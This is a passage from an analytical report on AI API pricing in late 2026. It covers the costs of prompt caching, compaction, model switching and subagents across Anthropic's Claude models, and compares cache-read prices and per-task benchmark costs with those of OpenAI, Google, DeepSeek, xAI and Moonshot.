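| Turns needed to break even | About 8 | About 29 |

Most of the cost of compaction is output, whose price didn't change, while the saving per turn fell by three quarters. The break-even point also depends heavily on the length of the summary. Anthropic's *Context editing* gives an example in which compaction leaves only 2,000–3,000 tokens. A 3,000-token summary of the same session would pay for itself after about two turns on Fable 5 and five on Fable 5.1. But a short summary is more likely to leave out something the agent needs. If the agent has to reload a 20,000-token file, storing it in the cache again costs $0.25, which cancels the savings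 from five or six turns on Fable 5.1.

If a developer turns on compaction, Anthropic's software development kit compacts at 100,000 tokens by default. At that size, a 20,000-token summary takes about 17 turns to pay for itself on Fable 5 and 64 on Fable 5.1. A developer who only wants to save money should set a higher threshold for Fable 5.1.

Clearing old tool results avoids the cost of writing a summary, but it breaks the cache from the first deleted result onwards. Suppose an agent removes 100,000 tokens and has to cache again the 80,000 remaining tokens that came after the first deletion. The deletion pays for itself in about 9 turns on Fable 5 and 39 on Fable 5.1. Removing only 5,000 tokens near the start of the session would take more than 1,700 turns to pay for itself on Fable 5.1. Anthropic's clear_at_least setting prevents such small deletions, but it is off by default.

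The best time to compact is before a long break. If the cache will expire during the break, summarizing the session first costs $1.30 on Fable 5.1, including storing the summary on return. Returning to the full history costs $2.50, and summarizing it after the break costs $3.25, because the model must process all 200,000 tokens as uncached input. Anthropic's *Maximizing the value of your Claude Code sessions* recommends compacting before stepping away, and this advice still holds after the price cut because the figures for Fable 5 are almost the same. For a one-hour break, however, keeping the cache alive costs only $0.60 and preserves the full history.

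If an agent has made a mistake, going back to an earlier point in the session is even cheaper. This removes only the latest messages, so the rest of the history still matches the cache and there is no summary to pay for.

### Accuracy and speed in long sessions

Shortening a session may improve the model's performance as well as reduce cost. Anthropic's *Using Claude Code* (April 2026) describes "context rot", in which the model performs slightly worse as its context grows, because its attention is spread over more tokens and old material distracts it. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* also says that response quality declines in longer conversations. Neither guide includes measurements, so they don't show how much accuracy an agent would lose at 200,000 tokens. *Using Claude Code* also predates Fable 5.1, which Anthropic says is better at reasoning over long contexts.

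Speed is a clearer reason, in principle, to keep the context short, because a longer context slows down every token the model writes. The earlier estimate for Llama 3.1 70B implies about 20 milliseconds per output token to reread a 200,000-token context and 2 milliseconds to reread a 20,000-token one. Claude may use much less memory per token, so the difference for Claude could be smaller.

Summaries can also reduce accuracy. Anthropic gives the example of a user who, after a long debugging session, asks Claude to fix a different warning that the summary left out. The company adds that, because of context rot, the model is "at its least intelligent point" when it compacts automatically. Anthropic considers compaction a poor fit for tasks that depend on exact details from early in the conversation.

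On Fable 5.1, an agent with fewer than about 30 turns left has little financial reason to write a long summary, so the choice of whether to compact should depend mainly on accuracy and speed. Developers can run the same tasks with and without compaction and compare success rates and costs.

### Changing models mid-session

Models can't share a cache, so moving the 200,000-token session to Opus 5 means storing it again for $1.25, whereas the next read on Fable 5.1 would cost $0.05. Later turns may not be cheaper either, because cache reads cost twice as much on Opus 5 as on Fable 5.1.

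In the earlier worked example, a turn adds 1,500 tokens to the cache and writes 500 tokens of output. With 200,000 tokens of context, that turn costs about $0.24 on Fable 5, $0.09 on Fable 5.1 and $0.12 on Opus 5. Switching from Fable 5 to Opus 5 would pay for itself after about 10 such turns, but switching from Fable 5.1 would never do so because each turn costs more on Opus 5. Opus 5.5 has cheaper reads than Fable 5.1, at $0.20 per million tokens. Switching from Fable 5.1 to Opus 5.5 costs $1.00 in cache writes and pays for itself after about 27 turns, assuming both models use the same number of tokens.

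Switching from Fable 5.1 to an earlier model mid-session also loses reasoning. According to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Fable 5.1*, Fable 5.1 can read thinking from earlier models, but they can't read its thinking. If a session moves to Opus 5, the API removes Fable 5.1's thinking from Opus 5's input. The customer doesn't pay for the removed tokens, but Opus 5 may have to work some things out again.

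Martin recommends changing models at compaction, when the agent has to store a new history anyway. Storing a 20,000-token summary costs $0.125 on Opus 5, half as much as on Fable 5.1. Claude Code's opusplan setting takes the opposite approach. It uses Opus to plan and Sonnet to carry out the plan, and each switch between them starts a new cache.

A customer may also have to switch models because Fable 5.1's safeguards decline a request. The developer can then send it to Opus 4.8 or Opus 5. Anthropic's *Fallback credit* describes a refund that lowers the charge for the stored history to the second model's cache-read price. For this session, the charge on Opus 5 would fall from $1.25 to $0.10. Developers who write their own retry software have to claim the credit within five minutes.

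### When subagents can share a cache

A normal Claude Code subagent has its own system instructions and tools, so it can't read the main session's cache. A fork copies the session's instructions, tools and history, so its first request can read that cache. Martin says this works only if the fork has an identical opening and uses the same model and effort level.

Subagents save less on Fable 5.1 than they did on Fable 5. Running a 20-turn side job in a main session with a 200,000-token context means rereading that context 20 times, which costs $4.00 on Fable 5 and $1.00 on Fable 5.1. Running the same job in a subagent that starts with 20,000 tokens costs $0.63 on Fable 5 and $0.35 on Fable 5.1. These figures leave out the new material that either approach would add.

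The saving of about $0.65 on Fable 5.1 is easy to lose. If the subagent first has to load 50,000 tokens that the main session already contains, storing and rereading them costs another $0.86, which makes the main session cheaper. On Fable 5, the subagent would still save about $1.80 in the same case. Subagents remain useful for jobs that produce a lot of output the main agent won't need, such as searching a log, and for work that a cheaper model can do.

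When several agents share the same context, starting one before the others costs less. If eight agents each send 200,000 tokens before any of them has stored the context, the cache writes cost $20.00. If seven of them wait until the first agent's reply begins, the total is $2.85 on Fable 5.1 and $3.90 on Fable 5. When Claude Code starts a group of agents with identical openings, it holds back all but the first for up to five seconds.

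### Changing effort and editing the history

On Fable 5, changing the effort level mid-session generally breaks the cache. With 200,000 tokens stored, that adds $2.30 to the cost of the next turn, the same as 46,000 output tokens would cost. On Fable 5.1, developers can change the effort level without storing the context again, so an agent can use high effort for a difficult step and low effort for the routine ones that follow. The feature is in beta, and developers have to put the new level in a message in the conversation instead of changing the setting for the whole request.

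Claude Code does this automatically for subscribers and API customers on version 2.1.260 or later, so Anthropic's general advice not to change effort mid-session is out of date for many Fable 5.1 users. Changing effort still breaks the cache for those who use Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud.

Fable 5.1 sometimes makes one tool call per turn where Fable 5 would have made several at once. Reading five files over five turns instead of one adds four reads of the existing context. With a context of 200,000 tokens, those four reads cost $0.20 in total, compared with $0.80 at the old price. Anthropic suggests adding a prompt instruction to group independent calls, which also saves time.

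Anthropic has also restricted how developers can manage the history. Its *Preserved thinking* explains that developers with API accounts created on or after August 31, 2026 can't edit the messages, tools or system instructions that come before a block of Fable 5.1's thinking. The API returns an error unless the developer agrees to drop the affected thinking, and dropping it can greatly increase output. Anthropic introduced the rule to prevent distillation, in which someone trains another model on Claude's output. A user could change earlier turns to get Claude to reveal reasoning that the API normally encrypts.

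The rule against editing earlier turns affects agents that trim old messages or insert reminders and later delete them. Even without the rule, those edits would usually break the cache, which could cost up to $2.50 each time in this session. Developers can instead use Anthropic's own compaction and context editing, or add a system message that applies to only one turn. They can also replace the entire history with a summary. Developers with older accounts can still edit earlier turns on Fable 5.1, but the rule applies to everyone on Fable 5.2.

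## Fable 5.1 compared with other Claude models on price

On September 1, 2026, Fable 5.1 cost twice as much as Opus 5, the next model down in Anthropic's range, for input ($10 versus $5 per million tokens), output ($50 versus $25) and cache writes. But it cost half as much for cache reads ($0.25 versus $0.50), so it could be cheaper overall for an agent that rereads a lot of context. This advantage lasted three weeks, until Anthropic released Opus 5.5, which cost less than Fable 5.1 for every kind of token.

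### When Fable 5.1 costs less than Opus 5

If both models use the same tokens, Fable 5.1 saves $0.25 per million cache reads. It adds $5 per million tokens of uncached input, $25 for output and $6.25 for five-minute cache writes. Dividing the extra charges by the saving gives the break-even point. Fable 5.1 is cheaper when:

cache reads > 20 × uncached input + 100 × output + 25 × cache writes

With one-hour cache writes, the last factor is 40 instead of 25.

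Every Opus 5 price is half the Fable 5 price, so the same tokens always cost half as much. Fable 5.1 can match that only if its lower cache-read price saves at least half of the Fable 5 bill, which means cache reads must make up at least two thirds of that bill. On a Fable 5.1 bill, where the reads are already discounted, the equivalent share is one third.

Most of the workloads described so far fall short of this. If Anthropic's typical workload costs 100 on Fable 5, it would cost 75 on Fable 5.1 and 50 on Opus 5. Even the highly agentic workload, which would cost 55 on Fable 5.1, would be slightly cheaper on Opus 5. The tokens in paddo's Fable 5 logs would cost about the same on Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.

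The earlier example, in which an agent starts with 20,000 tokens and adds 1,500 per turn, breaks even at turn 100.

| Turns | Fable 5.1 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $0.73 | $0.45 |
| 50 | $3.10 | $2.58 |
| 100 | $6.92 | $6.93 |
| 200 | $17.36 | $21.26 |

Each new turn is cheaper on Fable 5.1 once the agent rereads more than 87,500 tokens, which happens at about turn 47. Fable 5.1's total cost stays higher for another 50 turns because its early turns cost more.

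### Measured costs on Fable 5.1 and Opus 5

Models rarely use the same number of tokens for the same task, and the difference between Fable and Opus depends on the test. At Opus 5's launch, The Decoder's *Anthropic claims its new Claude Opus 5 delivers near Fable 5 performance* reported that it offered nearly the same results at half the token rates. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* put its CursorBench 3.2 score, at max effort, within 0.5% of Fable 5's best, at half the cost per task. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude Debuts Another Opus* gave the costs as $8.23 for Opus 5 and $17.32 for Fable 5. Since Opus 5's token prices were half of Fable 5's, the two models must have used nearly the same number of tokens, weighted by price.

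The same article reports a smaller gap on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, where Opus 5 cost $2.03 per task at max effort and Fable 5 cost $2.75. Opus 5 costs half as much per token, so it must have used about 48% more tokens, weighted by price.

Two tests compare Opus 5 with Fable 5.1. Cognition ran both models at medium effort on FrontierCode 1.1 Extended, and Bray had each model build the meeting planner twice at high effort. The table shows what each model cost, and what its tokens would have cost at the other model's prices.

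| | Fable 5.1 | Fable 5.1's tokens at Opus 5's prices | Opus 5 | Opus 5's tokens at Fable 5.1's prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognition, per task | $2.68 | $2.50 | $3.51 | $3.56 |
| Bray, per build | $7.00 | $4.29 | $11.83 | $13.99 |

Fable 5.1 cost less than Opus 5 in both tests, although either model's tokens would have cost less at Opus 5's prices. Fable 5.1's advantage therefore came from using fewer tokens. On Cognition's benchmark, it read about 3 million cached tokens per task, a third fewer than Opus 5's roughly 4.5 million.

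Opus 5 ended up more expensive only partly because its cache reads cost twice as much, which is the reason Cognition gives. Fable 5.1's tokens included about 3.1 million cache reads, short of the about 3.8 million that the break-even formula requires if the uncached input is treated as five-minute cache writes. The price cut was still necessary, because at the old cache-read price Fable 5.1 would have cost $4.99, much more than Opus 5.

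In Bray's builds, Fable 5.1 would have been cheaper than Opus 5 even without the cut, at $8.58. Opus 5 wrote less output but took 85 turns instead of 32 and read six times as many cached tokens. It averaged 38 minutes, compared with 18 for Fable 5.1. The size of the price gap is very uncertain. One of the two Opus 5 builds cost $15.72, so the other must have cost about $7.94, less than a dollar above Fable 5.1's average.

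On Bray's three short, tightly specified prompts, Fable 5.1 cost 2.05 times as much as Opus 5 at low effort, 1.75 times at high and 2.75 times at max. Without cache reads, the same tokens would cost exactly twice as much on Fable 5.1. The gap was widest at max effort because Fable 5.1 wrote 10,026 output tokens and Opus 5 wrote 6,201.

Bray concludes that Opus 5 is the better choice for a clearly specified task and Fable 5.1 for an open one. This is plausible, since an open brief leaves the model to decide when to stop. But the short prompts also ran without tools, while the builds took dozens of turns with tools, so the length of the job could explain the result equally well. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to give both models a long job with a detailed specification.

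### Opus 5.5 undercuts Fable 5.1

Anthropic released Opus 5.5 on September 22. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5.5* lists the model at $4 for input, $20 for output and $0.20 for cache reads, and says it performs at Fable 5.1's level on most work. Franzen's *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that five-minute cache writes cost $5, down from $6.25 on Opus 5.

Fable 5.1 costs more than Opus 5.5 for any mix of tokens if both models use the same number. According to Franzen's headline, Opus 5.5 is 60% cheaper. That is true of input, output and cache writes, but cache reads are only 20% cheaper, so an agent saves less than 60%. The tokens that Fable 5.1 used on Cognition's benchmark cost $2.68, and would cost $1.38 on Opus 5.5. Opus 5.5 could use 94% more tokens, in the same mix, before it cost as much as Fable 5.1.

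Anthropic estimates that typical work costs about 40% less on Opus 5.5 than on Opus 5. Unlike the 25% estimate for Fable 5.1, that estimate includes savings from using fewer tokens. If cache reads make up a third of a typical Opus 5 bill, as Anthropic's figures imply for Fable 5, the new prices alone would save about 33%. Using 10% fewer tokens would then bring the total saving to about 40%.

Little in the benchmark results justified paying more for Fable 5.1 than for Opus 5.5. In the table that Anthropic later published for Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 scores higher than Fable 5.1 on every measure except one of the two ways of scoring AA-Briefcase, a test of office work, where Fable 5.1 leads by 0.3 points. On FrontierCode 2.0, Opus 5.5 scores 45.5% and Fable 5.1 scores 32.4%. These are Anthropic's own comparisons, mostly at each model's highest effort setting, and results could differ on an individual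 customer's tasks.

### The rest of the range

Anthropic changed its prices three more times by November. Sonnet 5.5, announced on September 28, kept Sonnet 5's prices, including $0.20 for cache reads (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5.5*, 2026). On October 7, Anthropic released Haiku 5.5 and halved the price of cache reads on Sonnet 5.5 (Riley, *Anthropic releases Claude Haiku 5.5 small model*, 2026) to $0.10 (Rijo, *Anthropic Haiku 5.5 costs 90% less than 4.5*, 2026). Fable 5.2 followed on November 9.

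| Price per million tokens | Released | Input | Output | Five-minute cache write | Cache read | Cache read as share of input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | September 1 | $10 | $50 | $12.50 | $0.25 | 2.5% |
| Opus 5.5 | September 22 | $4 | $20 | $5 | $0.20 | 5% |
| Sonnet 5.5, at launch | September 28 | $2 | $10 | $2.50 | $0.20 | 10% |
| Sonnet 5.5, new price | October 7 | $2 | $10 | $2.50 | $0.10 | 5% |
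| Haiku 5.5, up to 100,000 tokens | October 7 | $0.10 | $0.50 | $0.125 | $0.01 | 10% |
| Fable 5.2 | November 9 | $8 | $40 | $10 | $0.20 | 2.5% |

At these prices, the cost gap between models in the worked example changes with the length of the session. This assumes that every model uses the same number of tokens.

| Model | 10 turns | 100 turns | 200 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | $0.73 | $6.92 | $17.36 |
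| Fable 5.2 | $0.58 | $5.54 | $13.89 |
| Opus 5.5 | $0.31 | $3.69 | $10.30 |
| Sonnet 5.5, at launch | $0.18 | $2.77 | $8.50 |
| Sonnet 5.5, new price | $0.16 | $1.85 | $5.15 |

Fable 5.2 costs 85% more than Opus 5.5 over 10 turns but only 35% more over 200, because cache reads cost the same on both. At launch, the price gap between Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 was also narrow in long conversations, which was a problem for Anthropic as the seller. Sonnet 5.5 was its cheaper model, but it saved customers only 17% over 200 turns. After the October cut, every Sonnet 5.5 price was half the Opus 5.5 price, so the saving was 50% at any length.

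The second table leaves out Haiku 5.5 because the assumption of equal token counts is weakest for that model. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5*, found that Haiku 5.5 split the same long prompt into about 1.25 times as many tokens as Haiku 4.5 did. Long agent sessions can also easily pass 100,000 tokens, and beyond that point Haiku 5.5's higher prices would bring cache reads to $0.05.

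Anthropic's fast mode generates output up to 2.5 times faster at double the standard rates, so Opus 5.5 in fast mode costs $8 for input and $40 for output, the same as Fable 5.2 at normal speed. But according to Anthropic's pricing page, fast mode also doubles the price of cache reads, to $0.40 on Opus 5.5. A long session would therefore cost more on fast Opus 5.5 than on standard Fable 5.2 if both used the same number of tokens.

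### What the cache-read prices suggest

Between September 28 and October 7, cache reads cost $0.25 on Fable 5.1 and $0.20 on both Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, although Fable's input price was five times Sonnet's. Since November 9, they have cost $0.20 on both Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, whose input prices differ by a factor of two. Anthropic therefore no longer uses a single rule to set every model's cache-read price from its input price.

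Anthropic may now use a separate rule for each tier to set cache-read prices. Vonk (2026), in *Claude Fable 5.2 is out*, points out that Fable 5.2 kept Fable 5.1's cache-read price at 2.5% of the input price. On that reading, cache reads on Fable 5.2 became cheaper only because the input price fell, and the match with Opus 5.5 at $0.20 is a coincidence.

The order of the cuts suggests a commercial reason for the ratios. Once cache reads on Fable 5.1 cost $0.25, the old 10% rule would have put Opus 5.5 at $0.40, making reads more expensive on the cheaper model. Anthropic set the Opus price at $0.20. Sonnet 5.5 then had the same cache-read price as Opus 5.5, and Anthropic halved Sonnet's price nine days after its launch. Each cut restored a reason to choose the smaller model for long sessions. But competitors' prices could have prompted the same changes, so the order is only suggestive.

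Serving costs could justify a lower ratio on larger models, but they don't easily explain all the cache-read prices. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 have the same price, which is twice that of Sonnet 5.5. Sonnet 5.5's price is in turn ten times what Haiku 5.5 charges for short prompts. Serving costs would follow that pattern only if the models' designs differed in just the right way.

Customers on older models haven't benefited from the cut. In early October, Anthropic's pricing page still listed cache reads at $0.50 on Opus 5 and $1.50 on Opus 4.1. Having an agent reread its context cost six times as much on Opus 4.1 as on Fable 5.1, and input and output cost 50% more.

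### Cost per task on the newer models

*Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) reports costs on FrontierCode 2.0 from Anthropic's system card. The benchmark is a newer, harder version of the one Cognition used in August. Fable 5.2 cost $6.72 per task at high effort, while Opus 5.5 cost $12.82 at max effort for nearly the same score, so the model with the higher token prices was again cheaper per task. Opus 5.5 must have used at least 1.9 times as many tokens, weighted by price.

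This comparison favors Fable 5.2, because max is usually the least economical setting. Fable 5.2 cost $44.70 per task at max effort and scored lower than it did at xhigh. At a lower setting, Opus 5.5 might come within a point or two of its best score for much less than $12.82, as other Claude models do on several benchmarks. A fairer test would compare each model at the cheapest setting that reaches a given score.

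Anthropic says Sonnet 5.5 costs up to 30% less per task than Sonnet 5. Both models launched at the same prices, so all of that saving came from lower token use. At its promotional rate of $2 for input and $10 for output, which Anthropic was still charging in late September, Sonnet 5 would have cost about $1.53 per task on the Intelligence Index, less than the larger Opus 4.8 at $1.97. The Decoder's *Claude Sonnet 5 continues Anthropic's pattern of hiding price increases* reported that Sonnet 5 cost more than Opus 4.8, at $2.29 per task, because Artificial Analysis had used Sonnet 5's planned regular prices.

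Anthropic recommends starting with Opus 5.5 for most everyday coding and office work, and using Fable 5.2 for the hardest technical problems. Franzen describes a compromise in which a cheaper model does the work and consults Fable as an advisor when it gets stuck. The advisor can't read the other model's cache, so a first consultation that includes a 200,000-token history costs at least $1.60 in input. On Opus 5.5, $1.60 would pay for 40 more cache reads of that history.

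## Price competition with other developers' models

Fable 5.1 was one of the most expensive models on the market by list price. But when Anthropic cut its cache-read price to $0.25 per million tokens, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese company Moonshot all charged more than that for cache reads on their leading models, even though they charged less than half as much as Anthropic did for input and output. By December, OpenAI and Google had also made cache reads cheaper relative to input.

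### Prices in early September

The table lists standard prices per million tokens from the websites of OpenAI (including its *GPT-6 Astra* page), Google, xAI (*grok-4.6*), DeepSeek (*Models & Pricing*) and Moonshot, whose brand is Kimi. The last column shows what 3 million cache-read tokens, 70,000 new input tokens and 21,000 output tokens would cost with each model, which is roughly what Fable 5.1 used on a typical FrontierCode task. New input counts as a cache write if the developer charges for cache writes.

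| Model | Input | Output | Cache write | Cache read | Read as share of input | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI, from September 3) | $10 | $50 | $12.50 | $1.00 | 10% | $4.93 |
| Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | $10 | $50 | $12.50 | $0.25 | 2.5% | $2.68 |
| Opus 5 (Anthropic) | $5 | $25 | $6.25 | $0.50 | 10% | $2.46 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | $4 | $20 | $5 | $0.40 | 10% | $1.97 |
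| Grok 4.6 (xAI) | $2 | $6 | None | $0.50 | 25% | $1.77 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | $3 | $15 | None | $0.30 | 10% | $1.43 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | $2 | $12 | Hourly storage | $0.20 | 10% | $0.99 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash (Google) | $0.75 | $3.75 | Hourly storage | $0.075 | 10% | $0.36 |
| V4-Pro (DeepSeek, peak hours) | $1.32 | $3.96 | None | $0.044 | 3.3% | $0.31 |
| V4-Flash (DeepSeek, peak hours) | $0.44 | $1.32 | None | $0.014 | 3.2% | $0.10 |

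The cut brought Fable's prices much closer to its rivals', though Fable is still not cheap. The workload costs about 1.4 times as much at Fable 5.1's prices as on GPT-5.6 Sol, whereas it would have cost 2.5 times as much at Fable 5's.

GPT-6 Astra came out two days after Fable 5.1, and CloudZero pointed out that the two models have the same headline prices. But Astra's cache reads cost four times as much as Fable 5.1's, so the workload costs 84% more on Astra.

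The table leaves out some charges. Google charges $4.50 per million tokens per hour for cache storage on Gemini 3.1 Pro, so keeping 100,000 tokens cached for an hour would add 45 cents, almost half the cost of the workload. Several developers also charge more for long prompts. All of Grok 4.6's prices double once a prompt reaches 200,000 tokens, and GPT-6 Astra's input and cache prices double above 272,000. Reusing 300,000 cached tokens therefore costs 60 cents on Astra and 7.5 cents on Fable 5.1, which has no such surcharge.

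DeepSeek's prices fall by half outside peak hours, which are 01:00–04:00 and 06:00–10:00 UTC on weekdays. Those are office hours in China.

### Who went below 10% first

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all charged 10% of the input price for cached tokens on their then-current models, according to Lumer and colleagues' January 2026 price list.

DeepSeek cut its cache-read prices below 10% of the input price more than four months before Anthropic did. On April 26, it announced a cut in cache-read prices on all its models to a tenth of their previous level (announcement reproduced in TechNews, 2026). It then listed cache reads at $0.0028 on V4-Flash, 2% of the input price, and at $0.003625 on V4-Pro, less than 1%. The Next Web's *DeepSeek cuts V4-Pro prices by 75%* (2026) called the price cuts a direct challenge to American developers' pricing.

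DeepSeek had raised its prices again by September 8. A cache read on V4-Pro now cost 12 times as much as before during peak hours and 6 times as much at other times. The cost of the fixed workload had risen from about 6 cents to between 15 and 31 cents. These increases left Fable 5.1 with the lowest ratio in the table, although DeepSeek's ratio had been lower in the spring and its actual price was still far below Fable 5.1's.

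Moonshot AI made a 75% cut before Anthropic did, lowering the price of cache reads on its kimi-k2-turbo model from $0.60 to $0.15 in November 2025. It cut the input price by about half and the output price by 20% at the same time, so cache reads still cost 13% as much as input.

Among the large American developers, Anthropic was the first to go below 10% on a leading text model.

### Why the ranking can mislead

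The fixed workload uses Fable 5.1's token counts. Another model might need twice as many turns to do the same job, or fail at it. Even the same text can have a different token count in another model, because developers split text into tokens differently.

The workload also assumes that about 98% of input tokens are cache reads. *Grok 4.6 pricing 2026* (Kharisma, 2026) reports a rate of 90.3% for Grok 4.6 on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many developers' models. At that rate, the workload would cost $5.47 on Fable 5.1, twice as much as in the table, and $2.11 on Grok, an increase of only 19%. Fable's low read price is therefore worth most to customers who rarely miss the cache.

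According to Kharisma's figures, OpenRouter's customers paid an average of $0.74 per million input tokens on Grok, well below the listed $2.00. If xAI charged 2.5% of the input price for cache reads, the average at its standard rates would be about $0.24.

### What independent tests found

Kryukov and Petrov tested 17 models from many developers on their Ruby on Rails tasks, with 63 runs per model. The table shows the five whose costs they give or imply. The Grok figures are approximate because Kryukov and Petrov report only that GLM 5.3 Flash, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched Grok's score at a fifteenth of the cost.

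| Model | Runs solved | Cost of 63 runs | Cost per solved run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 58 | $75 | $1.29 |
| Opus 5 | 58 | $120 | $2.07 |
| Fable 5 | 57 | $146 | $2.56 |
| Grok 4.6 | About 52 | About $50 | About $0.95 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 52 | $3.31 | $0.06 |

Opus 5 is slightly cheaper than Fable 5.1 on the fixed workload, but here it cost 60% more for the same number of solved runs. Grok still cost about a third less per run than Fable 5.1, but it solved fewer runs, so the difference per solved run was closer to a quarter.

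GLM 5.3 Flash was more than 20 times cheaper than Fable 5.1 per solved run. Fable 5.1 can still be the better choice for some customers, because someone has to notice and fix the failures. It solved six more runs for about $72 more, or $12 for each additional success. A company that pays a developer more than $12 to deal with a failed attempt would save money with Fable 5.1. For Fable 5, the equivalent figure was about $29. These figures are rough because the gap between the two success rates is 9 or 10 percentage points, with a standard error of about 6.

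The cheapest models do not appear equivalent to Fable 5.1, which solved 92% of its runs. DeepSeek's V4 Flash solved 65% and Gemini 3.7 Flash solved 71%. Kimi K3 came much closer, at 90%. On the fixed workload, Kimi K3 could use 88% more tokens than Fable 5.1 before it cost as much, so it may have been the strongest rival on value, but confirming that would require its actual bill.

Artificial Analysis found the opposite for Opus 5. At max effort, Opus 5 cost $2.34 per task and scored 63, while Fable 5.1 cost $3.76 and scored 66. GPT-5.6 Sol at max effort and Grok 4.6 at high effort both scored 61. Fable 5.1 needed few tokens for its scores. For every model setting that scored higher than GPT-5.6 Sol at medium effort, a Fable 5.1 setting scored at least as high using no more tokens. However, using fewer tokens doesn't guarantee a lower bill. Across the index, Sol at medium effort wrote 12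 million output tokens and Fable 5.1 at low effort wrote 13.1 million, but each Fable output token cost 2.5 times as much.

Cognition argues that customers should compare costs per completed task because token prices mislead. The Rails results support this, but the cost per task also depends on the test and the effort setting. Cognition's benchmark and Artificial Analysis' index would have led a customer choosing between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 to opposite conclusions.

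### How rivals changed their prices

By December, OpenAI and Google were charging 5% of the input price for cache reads on their newest leading models. The rival prices in the next table come from OpenAI's November 21 list and Google Cloud, including the Google prices that took effect on December 1. The workload is the same as before.

| Model | Input | Output | Cache write | Cache read | Read as share of input | Workload |
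|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 | $40 | $10 | $0.40 | 5% | $2.74 |
| Fable 5.2 | $8 | $40 | $10 | $0.20 | 2.5% | $2.14 |
| Opus 5.5 | $4 | $20 | $5 | $0.20 | 5% | $1.37 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | $4 | $20 | None | $0.20 | 5% | $1.30 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | $3 | $15 | None until January 12 | $0.15 | 5% | $0.98 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | $2 | $10 | $2.50 | $0.10 | 5% | $0.69 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 | $10 | $2.50 | $0.10 | 5% | $0.69 |

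The three companies' prices had become very similar. Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.2 Sol cost the same for every kind of token in the table, and Opus 5.5 differs from Gemini 4 Argon only in its charge for cache writes. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra differ only in the price of cache reads, which makes the workload 28% more expensive on Astra, down from 84% in September.

OpenAI also competes on how long it stores context. It charges 1.25 times its input price to cache context for 30 minutes, while Anthropic charges the same multiple of its own input price for five minutes. OpenAI also offers a 12-hour cache at 2.5 times the input price, while Anthropic offers a one-hour cache at twice the input price. An agent that waits 20 minutes for a test to finish would keep its cache on GPT-6.2 Astra but lose a five-minute cache on Fable 5.2 unless the developer refreshed it.

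Google is moving toward the same structure. From January 12, 2027, it will charge 1.25 times the input price for cache writes on Gemini 4 Neon, adding about 5 cents to the cost of the workload. Gemini 4 Argon also became more expensive after November 30, when Google stopped returning half of customers' spending on it as credits. The workload now costs $1.30 instead of $0.65.

The order of the changes helps to show who was responding to whom.

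| Date in 2026 | Change in the ratio of cache reads to input |
|---|---|
| September 1 | Anthropic releases Fable 5.1 at 2.5%, down from 10% on Fable 5 |
| September 3 | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra at 10% |
| September 22 | Anthropic releases Opus 5.5 at 5% |
| September 28 | Anthropic announces Sonnet 5.5 at 10% |
| September 29 | OpenAI releases GPT-6.1 Sol at 5%, down from 10% on GPT-6 Sol |
| October 7 | Anthropic lowers Sonnet 5.5 to 5% |
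| October 26 | OpenAI releases GPT-6.1 Terra at 5% |
| November 6–21 | OpenAI adds GPT-6.2 Astra to its list at 5% |
| By November 30 | Google lists the Gemini 4 models at 5% |

The strongest sign of a direct response to a competitor is Anthropic's cut to the cache-read price of Sonnet 5.5. The model launched at the prices OpenAI had listed for GPT-6 Sol the day before, including $0.20 for cache reads. According to Puter's *OpenAI API Pricing* (2026), OpenAI then kept the same input and output prices for GPT-6.1 Sol but halved the cache-read price to $0.10. Anthropic made the same change to Sonnet 5.5 eight days later. It may also have wanted to restore the gap between Sonnet and Opus, but matching OpenAI explains the timing better.

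Whether Anthropic's September cut caused OpenAI's is less certain. OpenAI had left its ratio at 10% for months after DeepSeek went lower, then changed it within four weeks of Fable 5.1 and one week of Opus 5.5. Like Fable 5.1's discount, GPT-6.1 Sol's applied only to cache reads. But on November 6, OpenAI still charged 10% for GPT-6 Astra, the model closest to Fable in price. If OpenAI had been worried mainly about Fable, it would probably have changed Astra first. OpenAI's ratio had also been falling before 2026, from 50% on GPT-4o to 10% on GPT-5.2, so it might have reached 5% without Anthropic's cut.

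Google's change is even harder to link to Anthropic's. On October 3, Google listed its new Gemini 3.8 Flash with a cache-read ratio of 10%, which was unchanged at the end of November. Google introduced a lower ratio only with Gemini 4, after both of its main rivals had lowered theirs.

Cache reads were also only part of the autumn's price competition. OpenAI charged $4 for input and $20 for output on GPT-5.6 Sol, then half as much on GPT-6 Sol. That lowered the cost of the fixed workload from $1.97 to $0.99, and the later cut to cache-read prices lowered it to $0.69. In dollars, the cut to input and output prices saved more than three times as much as the cache-read cut.

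### What customers did

Cognition is the clearest case of a customer that changed models because of the new price. It moved its Opus 5 traffic to Fable 5.1, which had cost less per task on Cognition's benchmark. Both are Anthropic models, so the switch took no business from a competitor. At list prices, Anthropic would earn 24% less from each task that moved.

Cheaper cache reads didn't remove the incentive to use other models. In its launch post, Cognition reports that Devin's Fusion mode, which uses a frontier model only for planning and review, scored 63.2 on FrontierCode at $1.43 per task, 47% less than Fable 5.1 alone cost for nearly the same score. Cognition later released SWE-2, a cheaper model of its own. The Fusion result suggests why a company like Cognition would want one, though it had reasons to rely less on suppliers regardless of Anthropic's cache-read price.

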